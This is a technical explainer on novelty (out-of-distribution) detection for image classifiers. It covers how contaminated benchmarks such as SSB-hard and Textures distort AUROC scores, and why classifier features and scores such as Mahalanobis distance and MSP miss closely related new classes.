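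Contamination also penalises better classifiers. One picture in the audit shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, a known class, and was confident enough to accept the picture. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that its detector rejected the picture, and the benchmark scored only that rejection as correct.

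### The arithmetic of contamination

Suppose that a share $c$ of the novel images is contaminated. Let $A$ be a detector's AUROC on the clean images, and let $B$ be the probability that a contaminated image gets a higher novelty score than a random known image. The measured AUROC is then a weighted average:

$$M = (1-c)\,A + c\,B$$

If contaminated images score like any other picture of a known class, $B$ is 1/2 and the formula becomes $(1-c)A + c/2$. A perfect detector ($A = 1$) would then reach only 79.2% on SSB-hard, 70.3% on Places and about 98% on OpenImage-O. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it would appear to miss about 40% of SSB-hard.

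Under this formula, a worse detector can score higher. On SSB-hard, a detector with $A$ = 90% that recognises the known objects ($B$ = 50%) scores 73.4%, while one with $A$ = 80% that often fails to recognise them ($B$ = 70%) scores 75.8%.

With $B$ at 1/2, contamination pulls every score towards 50%, and on SSB-hard it shrinks the difference between two detectors by about two fifths. It can't explain a score near 50%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an SSB-hard AUROC of 48.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The formula corrects this to 47.4% on clean images, so the detector does badly even without contamination.

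Most published SSB-hard scores lie below the 79% ceiling. Long, Zhang and colleagues tested ten post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2026), with scores from 63.8% to 77.2%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 76.1% for its own method on a small transformer. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports a score above the ceiling, 80.6% for a baseline method called GEN. Sampling error in the audit could explain this, since a contamination rate of 37% would raise the ceiling to 81.5%. But GEN would then have to be almost perfect on the clean part of SSB-hard, and it reached only 88.8% on NINCO with the same network.

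Results on Textures show more clearly that contaminated images do not always score like known ones. If they did, the ceiling would be 87%, or 90% in a version without four overlapping categories, where the audit still found 20% contamination. The best detector that Long and colleagues tested, SCALE, scored 97.5%. Even if it had ranked every clean image correctly, the contaminated ones would have had to rank as more novel than known images nearly 90% of the time. A careful human inspector may recognize a close-up of stripes as a zebra, but it doesn't look much like the zebras in ImageNet.

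Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a vision transformer on their 400 Species images before and after removing the contaminated ones. At 95% acceptance, the Mahalanobis miss rate fell from 49.5% to 16.3%, and the MSP miss rate from 66.2% to 40.7%. These figures imply that the Mahalanobis detector had accepted about 75% of the contaminated images and MSP about 86%. Both rates are well above those for clean novel images. Known objects that are small or half hidden would explain why the rates are still below 95%.

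Setting $B$ to 1/2 probably corrects too much for SSB-hard. It would raise SCALE's score from 77.2% to 96.6% and MSP's from 72.1% to 87.8%. On NINCO, whose images are clean, SCALE scores 85.2% and MSP scores 80.2%. SSB-hard's classes were meant to be difficult, so it would be odd if they were that much easier than NINCO's.

Long and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the ResNet-50's features to tell SSB-hard from ImageNet-1K, using half of the SSB-hard images as labelled examples. It reached 96.8%, far above the 79% ceiling. They take this as a sign that the features contain differences that current detectors fail to use, and that SSB-hard is worth more research. But a detector should ignore some of those differences. A classifier with labelled examples can learn that rainbow lorikeets count as novel, while a detector given only the class "lorikeet" should accept them. The 79%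 figure is roughly what a detector would score if it flagged every clean image and treated the contaminated ones as ordinary known images. A higher score is possible, but some of the excess would come from false alarms on known objects.

### The gap without the worst sets

Leaving out the badly contaminated sets gives a rough estimate of how much they contribute to the gap between near and far novelty. In OpenOOD's ImageNet grouping, this leaves NINCO as the near set and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as the far sets. The table shows the far AUROC minus the near AUROC, in percentage points, using the ResNet-50 scores from Long and colleagues.

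| Detector | Gap with all five sets | Gap without SSB-hard and Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Energy | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| ASH | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| SCALE | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.7 | 4.9 |

For the first four detectors, the gap shrinks by 23% to 32%. The nearest-neighbour gap shrinks by 71%, mostly because that detector is unusually good on Textures (96.0%) and unusually bad on SSB-hard (63.8%). Errors in the test sets can't account for all of these reductions, because dropping SSB-hard also removes classes chosen for their closeness to known ones, and Textures contains a kind of image that the other sets lack. Contamination may account for roughly a quarter to a third of the ImageNet gap for most of these detectors, and most of the gap would probably remain if every test set were clean.

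### What detectors still miss on NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects". Bitterwolf and colleagues first chose candidate classes and checked each against dictionary definitions, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia. They excluded anything that could fit any reading of an ImageNet label. For example, they didn't count Sumatran orangutans as novel, because the label "orangutan" covers both species even though ImageNet gives the scientific name of the Bornean one. They did count the northern elephant seal, which doesn't fit the ImageNet class "sea lion", in part because it has no external ears.

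They then inspected every image, with a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet labels on screen to help them remember the 1,000 classes. They removed any picture that showed, or might have shown, an object from one of these classes. The remaining images fall into 64 classes. More than half are species of animals, plants or microbes, most of them from the Species collection, and the others include foods, household objects and a few scenes. The researchers aimed for variety and difficulty because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be given.

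Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the lowest average miss rate of the detectors tested on NINCO, at 27.5%. Its AUROC, averaged over the classes, was 95.0%. Results varied widely between classes, as the table shows. The table also includes Mahalanobis distance on a ConvNeXt with the same kind of pretraining. The brackets give the known class that the networks often confused with the novel one.

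| Novel class | Missed by transformer | Missed by ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal (sea lion) | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider (barn spider) | 91% | 87% |
| Donuts (bagel) | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla (burrito) | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese (carbonara) | 69% | 75% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 8% | 92% |
| California pitcher plant | 0% | 2% |

No class has more than 176 images, and the fur seal has only 91, so small differences mean little. The fur seal result is still hard to dismiss, because ten of the eleven scores that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried on the transformer accepted more than 95% of the fur seals, and the eleventh accepted 76%. The silverfish failure depended on the score. On the ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of the silverfish pictures but the energy score accepted only 11%, so the network's output did contain enough information to reject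 most of them.

Results are much worse without pretraining on a larger collection. With the twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, the best combination of network and score missed 54% of images in an average class, and a ResNet-50 with MSP missed 72%. Known objects in the pictures can't explain any of these misses, unless the inspectors overlooked some.

### ImageNet-OOD and its exclusions

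Most of NINCO's pictures come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may react to differences in how they were taken or selected. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) made this criticism of NINCO and OpenImage-O in *ImageNet-OOD*. They took all the images in their own set from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

They started from all the classes in a processed version of ImageNet-21K and removed the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, which is an ImageNet-1K class. They then removed all organisms, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. WordNet doesn't link cattle to "herbivore", for instance, so the "herbivore" class would have stayed in and brought pictures of cattle with it.

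In the third step, the researchers removed classes that a coarser version of the classifier would already cover. A network that has learned only dogs and vehicles, for example, may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case it is unclear whether a cat should count as novel. Finally, the researchers spent 20 hours looking at sample images and choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. They then spent six hours removing individual mistakes, which left 31,807 images.

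Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows the average AUROC on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O for six of the detectors.

| Detector | ImageNet-OOD | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 76.0 |

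The best method on ImageNet-OOD beats MSP by less than a point. ASH is 5.5 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O but slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Both sets are nearly free of contamination, so contamination can't explain the difference. Newer detectors may gain on OpenImage-O partly by responding to how its pictures look, and the researchers' separate experiments with restyled and corrupted images support this.

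MSP scores about 80% on ImageNet-OOD, a clean set, even though the set has no seals, spiders or birds and its third filter removes many of the closest relatives of known classes. The remaining classes include fried eggs and capacitors. A new class evidently doesn't have to be a near relative of a known one to be difficult, at least when the pictures come from the same source. These omissions also make ImageNet-OOD a poor test of whether a wildlife classifier will detect a new species. NINCO is strongest in that area, but it has only 64 classes and is much less informative about manufactured objects.

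MSP gets around 80% on both sets, but the nearest-neighbour score gets 80.0% on NINCO with the ResNet-50 that Long and colleagues used, and 59.3% on ImageNet-OOD across the 13 networks. Different networks and settings may explain some of that difference. Still, a developer could judge the same method very differently depending on which clean set they used.

### A trained class with the wrong label

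An error in the reference data, the known examples that a detector uses to learn what is familiar, can do more damage than known objects in the test images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a case in a test on scanned documents from the Tobacco collection. One detector switched off parts of the network at random and measured how much the network's internal representation of a document changed. With memos as the novel class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also did poorly, at 55.5% and 63.4%.

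The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network and reran the test five times with different random seeds. The detector's average AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the scores of the two older methods rose to 93.7% and 92.4%. The problem was also fixed without retraining (93.6%) when the novel class was advertisements, which the original network had not been trained on.

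Balachandran turned the episode into a test for other benchmarks. A linear classifier given the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly, because the network had learned to separate them, while detectors without the labels failed. The test therefore flags a pair of datasets when the classifier reaches at least 95% and both Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours stay below 65%. In trials, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

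Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairings of a known and a novel set, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The test flagged only the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. Balachandran judges that pair hard in itself rather than faulty, because CIFAR-100's fine-grained classes already cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad classes look like. The labelled classifier scored 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%, both close to the cut-offs, and the test did not flag the transformer on the same pair.

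This is reassuring about one mistake, but it doesn't clear the benchmarks of contamination. STL-10, another of the novel sets, shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If its classes are equally common, about 90% of its pictures belong to classes a CIFAR-10 network was trained on, yet the test did not flag it for either network. The better detector scored 77% on one network and 80% on the other. If pictures from the shared classes had scored like CIFAR-10 images, even a detector that perfectly separated the remaining class would have reached only 55%. The detectors were presumably reacting to how the STL-10 pictures look, and the benchmark counted those detections as correct. Balachandran also leaves a survey of ImageNet-scale benchmarks to future work.

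### Are the hard classes just arbitrary?

One could object that a test with clean labels can still be unfair, because some class boundaries are conventions that a picture can't settle. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin unless they compare their sizes side by side. ImageNet-21K has a class for the aqualung, a diver's breathing apparatus, but nearly all of its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class. Yang and colleagues excluded the viola and aqualung classes for this reason. On this view, a detector that accepts a fur seal as a sea lion has made a mistake that most people would make too.

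Bitterwolf and colleagues accept that the fur seal and the cat-faced spider are hard for people to identify. But they report that a vision transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include fur seals, labelled 92% of NINCO's fur seal pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". So the difference is visible in the pictures, and a network of the same kind can learn it. The objection that the pictures are hard for people also doesn't apply to the donuts or the spaghetti bolognese, which most people would recognise at once.

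The reply shows that the boundary is real, but not that training would push a classifier with one label for sea lions to learn where that class ends. Long and colleagues used the dog breeds in ImageNet to test how much the labels matter. They trained one ResNet-50 on 100 breeds as separate classes, and another on the same breeds merged into a single "dog" class, plus 99 classes of other things. They then tested how well detectors could flag 26 breeds that neither model had seen. With merged labels, all ten post-hoc detectors performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 50% and 53%. With separate labels, MSP rose from 51% to 74% and energy from 52% to 76%, although the same dog pictures were available for training.

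Long and colleagues conclude that a new dog breed is a fair test for a classifier only if it has learned individual breeds rather than the single label "dog". This rule is sensible for comparing detectors, but it is little help to someone who has to use one. A nature app with a single label for sea lions would still need to send a photo of a fur seal to an expert.

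## Why classifier features miss closely related new classes

Suppose a network trains on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts every weight to lower it. Weights that respond to fur lower the loss because fur separates cats from vehicles. Weights that respond to muzzle length hardly lower it further, because fur is already enough to identify the cats. Training therefore does little to build a feature for muzzle length, and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, tends to shrink any trace of one that was there at the start.

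Dogs have fur, ears and legs, as cats do, so such a network should place them among the cats. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on the three classes from CIFAR-10. The network correctly labelled 95% of test images from those classes. In a two-dimensional projection of its features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

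### Directions that separate the known classes

Long and colleagues worked out a simplified version of this argument mathematically. They model each known class as a round Gaussian cloud of inputs with centre $\mu_k$ and train a linear classifier on $K$ such classes. The differences between the centres span what they call the semantic difference space:

$$\mathcal S = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \mu_2-\mu_3,\ \dots,\ \mu_{K-1}-\mu_K\}$$

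With $K$ known classes, this space has at most $K-1$ dimensions. Under mild assumptions about training, the trained classifier has zero weight on every direction perpendicular to $\mathcal S$. If a novel class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier gives both the same outputs, however far apart the classes are.

They checked this on artificial data with four numbers per example. The four known classes have centres at $(\pm2, \pm2, 2, 2)$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so only the first two numbers separate them. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for two of the novel classes.

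| Centre of novel class | Distance to nearest known centre | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 78.4 | 75.2 |

Of the two classes, only the closer one is detectable. Long and colleagues left detectors that measure distance on the four raw numbers out of this test because they would easily catch the distant class. With a deep network, a distance score has no such advantage if the features have already lost the difference.

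The argument is less secure for real networks than for this linear case. Long and colleagues also prove a version for non-linear models, which they describe as a conceptual extension, but it requires conditions such as statistically independent inputs. The pixels of a photograph aren't independent, so for photographs the argument rests on experiments.

Their best experiment on this question uses DomainNet, a collection of pictures labeled by both object and style, such as painting or clip art. They trained one ResNet-50 to name 300 kinds of object and another to name five styles, using the same pictures. Then they tested both on 50 new kinds of object in familiar styles. MSP reached 75.1% on the object network and 51.4% on the style network. All ten post-hoc detectors scored between 49% and 53% on the style network. This comparison is cleaner than the dog-breed experiment because only the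 labels changed, whereas the network with a single "dog" label also trained on 99 other classes.

The same reasoning partly explains why far novelty is usually easier to detect. When Long and colleagues showed pictures of things other than dogs to the network trained only on 100 dog breeds, MSP scored 95.2%, against 74.0% for new breeds. They suggest that an ice cream stands out because it contains nothing that the network associates with any breed. But far novelty isn't always easy to detect. Li and colleagues trained a very small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The number of classes may explain the difference. Training on a hundred breeds can give up to 99 directions in which an ice cream might look odd, while training on two classes gives only one direction, and a dog has to fall somewhere along it.

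### Two kinds of error in feature distances

A detector can fail because the features contain no usable difference between known and novel images, or because its distance formula doesn't capture it. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet-1K, on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist.

To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's features and learns from labelled examples to tell known images from novel ones. They call the probe an oracle because an ordinary detector has no labelled novel examples. They then helped Mahalanobis distance in a more limited way, by computing the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the known and novel features combined and keeping the first 32, 64, 128 or 256,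 whichever gave the highest AUROC.

Let $A_M$ be the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_B$ its AUROC with the best number of components, and $A_P$ the AUROC of the probe. The total shortfall from a perfect score then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1 - A_P)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_B - A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant directions}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A_B)}_{\text{other}}$$

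Keeping only the best components added more than 10 points on average. On the transformers, this gain accounted for nearly all the difference between Mahalanobis distance and the probe. Much of what the detector missed was therefore present in the features, but other directions masked it.

The best components differed from one novel set to another. With the smaller transformer, the top 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. A developer who doesn't know which new classes will appear can't choose the components in advance.

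A linear probe can't establish that no detector using those features could remove the first part of the error, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. A nearest-neighbour score can draw curved boundaries, so it could in principle separate classes that no flat boundary separates. The probe can also overestimate what a detector could achieve, because it learns from examples of the same novel set it is later tested on and can pick up the look of that collection or memorise particular classes. The split is still a useful diagnosis, as long as the probe's score isn't treated as an exact upper limit.

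### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The formula for Mahalanobis distance shows why irrelevant directions do so much harm. If the axes are rotated to line up with the shared covariance matrix, the distance to a class centre becomes a sum over directions:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the image lies from the class centre in direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of known images in that direction. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, so each adds about 1 to a known image's total, whether or not it is related to what the image shows. Every extra direction also adds random variation to the total.

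As a rough calculation, suppose the directions are independent and Gaussian, and novel images raise the sum by 20 on average, entirely through 120 useful directions. A detector using only those 120 directions would have an AUROC of about 80%. Adding 480 directions in which novel and known images look alike would reduce it to about 66%, even though novel images would still raise the sum by 20 on average.

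Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The novel images lay further out than the known ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the rest, both groups lay about equally far out, and those directions made up a large share of the total. Their correction subtracts a second distance, measured to a single Gaussian that they fit to all the training features without regard to class:

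$$S_{\text{RMD}}(z) = \min_k \left[\,\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\,\right]$$

In a direction where all the class averages are the same, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian nearly coincide, so the two distances cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall Gaussian is much wider than any single class, so most of the class distance remains after the subtraction. The result, called the relative Mahalanobis distance, requires no novel images and has no settings to tune.

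With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the new one, the correction raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above MSP's 80.1%. With the sets swapped, it raised the AUROC only from 88.5% to 89.7%. So on these tests the correction mostly brings a weak detector up to the level of the simplest baseline.

The cancellation can also hide a new class, as it does in the artificial data of Long and colleagues. One novel class, centred at (2, 2, −2, −2), differs from the known class at (2, 2, 2, 2) only in the last two numbers. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the raw numbers is 0 at the known centre and 32 at the novel one. The relative distance is −1.6 at both, because no known classes differ in the last two numbers and the correction therefore discards them. A novel class at (0, 2, 2, 2) still stands out, with a relative distance of 3.2. Relative Mahalanobis works when a new class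 differs from the known classes in the same ways that they differ from each other, but it can discard the evidence when the new class differs in other ways.

Which of the two distances works better depends on the new class, so it can't be determined from known images alone. Balachandran makes a related point about ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the novel features have the same covariance as the known ones but a different average, the detector's AUROC depends only on the length of the shift after scaling by the covariance, not on its direction. A classifier with labelled novel examples can learn that direction and score inputs along it. A detector fitted only to known data has to treat all directions alike or weight them by some general rule, and any such rule handles some new classes badly.

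Modelling the known images more accurately doesn't solve this either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the model fitted known ImageNet images less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

In later results, the effect of the relative correction depended heavily on the network. Ren and colleagues found that it raised performance from 67.2% to 79.9% on a transformer pretrained on other data and not yet adapted to CIFAR-100. After they fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-100, ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 94.4% and the relative version 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't separate the known classes, leaving little for the correction to cancel. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that the correction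 helped on ResNets, but on transformers it made little difference or worsened performance. The components chosen with novel images still clearly improved performance on transformers.

### Doubt about which label applies

MSP and the other logit scores can't recover a difference that is missing from the features, because the network computes the logits from those features. MSP has a further weakness that comes from what the softmax represents. For an image $x$ and a known class $k$, the rules of probability give

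$$P(k \mid x) = P(k \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

where "known" means that the image belongs to one of the known classes. Every training image does belong to one, so training fits the softmax to the first factor, which answers the question of which known label fits best. A novelty detector needs the second factor. The two often go together, since an unfamiliar object may match several labels weakly, but nothing guarantees it.

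A classifier can be uncertain about an image because it shows several familiar objects. A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it fits three ImageNet classes, and a sensible classifier will spread its probability over them. MSP then wrongly gives the picture a high novelty score. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet test images that fit more than one label. When they used only these as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the novel ones, logit scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. In the original tests of ImageNet-OOD, with ordinary ImageNet images as the known set, MSP averaged about 80%.

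The opposite mistake is a confident label on a novel object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap, in which new classes that closely resemble known ones tend to be confused with them at high confidence. This mistake is common even on ImageNet-OOD, which excludes many of the closest relatives. Li and colleagues report that, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known-class images, MSP on a ResNet-50 missed 77% of the ImageNet-OOD images and the largest logit missed 80%. They also cite the "striped" category of Textures, where all the logit scores they tried did about as well as chance. That example is weaker evidence because some of the striped pictures show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

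Epistemic uncertainty is a model's uncertainty about its own weights. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing the predictions of several networks or of many plausible settings of one network's weights. It could replace softmax confidence if softmax measures the wrong kind of uncertainty, but Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as known data accumulates. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, a model would have no uncertainty left about its weights, but the world would contain just as many novel classes.

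They tested this by fitting a final layer for those three classes on top of a ResNet-18's features and estimating the uncertainty in that layer's weights. As they added training data, novelty detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary network with a single set of weights. The test covers only the last layer, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from networks that learn different features.

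Combining the two families of scores has limited benefit. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score. The sum outperformed either score alone for some networks on Textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores fail when a network gives a new class the same features as a known class.

### Missing features and new ones

The largest logit and the energy score are harder to describe as measures of doubt between labels, because they keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The familiarity hypothesis attributes this level to the presence of familiar features. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of features, $\sum_j w_{kj} z_j$. Many features detect patterns such as fur or a wheel rim, and those with positive weights raise the logit when their pattern is present. A novel object contains fewer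 of the patterns that any known class needs, so all the logits stay low. On this view, the detector works mainly because familiar features are missing, and it hardly responds to new ones.

That would explain why a network trained on lions and tigers produces high logits for a leopard but lower ones for a car. The leopard has the fur, whiskers, paws and cat's face that the network learned to detect, while the car has almost none of these patterns. The leopard's spots lower the logits only if the network has a feature for spots and that feature has a negative weight.

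In one of several tests, proponents of the hypothesis trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted each image's strongly active features, those with a value above 1. Images of the six known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the other four had about six.

A second experiment used photographs with outlines drawn around the objects. The researchers blurred the object in each picture and left the background alone to see which features depended on the object. They then measured how much each group of features contributed to the novelty score in 857 pictures of novel classes. Weak responses from features that normally activate when a known object is present explained nearly all the variation. In the picture with the highest novelty score, these features lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally turn off when a known object is present lowered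 it by 1.1, and the remaining features lowered it by less than 0.2 in total.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a familiar object. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC for telling known from novel pictures fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Detectors should also miss a novel animal photographed beside a familiar one, because the familiar animal supplies all the features needed for a high logit.

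Another prediction was that training on extra labelled classes would help by giving the network more specific features. The researchers took ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100 and added the other 80 to the training data, then ignored those 80 when computing the novelty score. The AUROC of the largest logit rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. This fits the hypothesis well, but it also fits the simpler idea that more labels preserve more detail.

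The prediction that the largest logit should beat Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. Mahalanobis distance weights features the same way for every class, so it should do worse if only the features relevant to a particular class matter. The largest logit did win by a wide margin in the proponents' own tests, which all used convolutional networks. But on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained transformer did best of all the detectors tested. So although the hypothesis explains well why logit scores work when they do, it doesn't reliably predict which detector will be best on a given network.

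### Detectors trained without labels

Known labels may cause a network to drop useful detail, but Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that detection can also fail completely when the network is trained without them. They call this failure label blindness. It can affect self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a task made from the pictures themselves. In SimCLR, for example, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, and in another method it learns to recognise how far a picture has been rotated. A detector can then measure distances in the resulting features.

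Their theorem imagines that each picture $x$ consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task depends only on $x_1$, while the labels that matter to the user depend only on $x_2$. For faces, $x_1$ might be the person's identity and $x_2$ the expression. Suppose the network learns a representation $z$ that is sufficient for its training task and as compressed as possible. Anything in $z$ about $x_2$ would be surplus, so the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is zero:

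$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

The representation $z$ then contains no information about the labels. Choosing particular expressions as the known classes doesn't change this, because selecting pictures by $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$. So no detector built on $z$ can distinguish a new expression from a known one.

Real networks don't compress perfectly, and real pictures don't divide into independent halves. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to cases where $z$ holds very little information about the labels, using a standard inequality that relates low information to a high error rate. Experiments are needed to determine how close an actual network comes to that condition.

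They designed a test for it called adjacent OOD detection, which randomly picks a quarter of a dataset's classes to be novel and keeps the rest as known. In a dataset of facial expressions, the same face can then appear among the known images with one expression and among the novel images with another. They present the test as new to OOD research, though it is close to the long-standing practice in open-set research of splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes. They add the choice of datasets whose images overlap heavily, which cover facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. The table gives the average AUROC over three random splits.

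| Training and score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |

Detectors trained without labels were close to chance on faces and cars and somewhat better on food. The classifier trained with labels did better on all three, but its FPR@95 was still between 81% and 89%. Training with labels keeps some of the relevant detail in the features, but it doesn't make the detector reliable.

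SimCLR did much better when Yang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the same way. They suggest that those classes look more different from one another, and that the SimCLR task happens to need the features that separate them. They advise that a detector trained without labels can be adequate if only near and far novelty are likely, or if confusing a new class with a known one does no harm. For example, mistaking a new disease for a known one does no harm if a program only has to report whether a scan shows any disease.

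### How much useful detail survives

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting novelty with a classifier trained only on known classes is "a wholly misspecified enterprise". They are right that the approach isn't guaranteed to work, because a network may lose exactly the difference that a new class depends on, and no score computed from its features can recover it. But this doesn't mean that networks usually lose it, and there is a good deal of evidence that ordinary training keeps much more than you would expect from the three-class example.

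The near scores themselves are the simplest evidence. If training removed everything that separates new classes from related known ones, the scores would be near 50%. On ImageNet-1K, most are well above that. Probes suggest that the features hold more still. The linear classifier that Long and colleagues trained on SSB-hard is one such probe, and they trained another on NINCO:

| Novel set | MSP | Best of ten detectors | Linear probe |
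|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1 | 77.2 | 96.8 |
| NINCO | 80.2 | 85.2 | 93.6 |

If the probe's performance is taken as the upper limit, the best detector closes 37% of the gap between MSP and that limit on NINCO, and 21% on SSB-hard. Both limits are probably too high, because each probe had labelled examples from its own novel set. Still, the probes could only use differences present in the features of a network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

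Better formulas can also reduce some of the remaining shortfall without using any novel images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the uneven performance of Mahalanobis distance to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which badly violate the method's Gaussian assumption. Scaling every vector to the same length before computing the distance improved results consistently across 44 networks, so the features contained useful information that the original distance missed.

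Balachandran's measurements on text and scanned documents support the same conclusion. In correctly built tests, a linear classifier given labelled novel examples usually beat the best detector by only 2 to 10 points on near novelty. The exception was a set of newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the classifier reached 88.2% and no detector exceeded 60%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the classifier used a summary of how the network responded to disturbances, while two of the three detectors used the network's ordinary features.

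Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they are describing different networks. A network needs very little detail to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, but it needs a great deal to distinguish a thousand classes, many of them closely related, and some of that detail will also separate classes it wasn't trained on. Long and colleagues tested this by merging ImageNet's labels into their parent categories and training again. Both the best detector and the probe did worse on every novel set. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes when a classifier has to be used to detect novelty, though they don't think this removes the underlying mismatch.

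Detecting a new class therefore depends less on the number of known classes than on whether some of them differ from each other in the way that the new class differs from them. ImageNet-1K has 126 classes related to dogs, so a network trained on it has to learn features of coats, ears and muzzles, which also help with an unfamiliar breed. It has a single class for sea lions and none for any other seal, so its labels don't require the network to learn features that separate a sea lion from a fur seal. The transformer that accepted nearly all of NINCO's fur seals had been pretrained with a separate label for fur seals before its developers fine-tuned it on the 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning may have erased the difference, or the difference may remain in directions that the detectors don't use. A linear probe trained on that network's features to separate fur seals from sea lions would help determine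 which explanation is right.

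## False alarms and missed errors on corrupted images

Suppose a night camera sends a grainy picture of a lion to the lion-and-tiger classifier. If the classifier still labels it "lion" and the detector raises an alarm, the system discards a correct answer. If the noise makes the classifier label it "tiger" and the detector raises no alarm, the system acts on a wrong answer. The picture may look equally unusual in both cases. To avoid both mistakes, the detector's score has to depend on whether the classifier still labels the picture correctly, not just on whether the picture is noisy.

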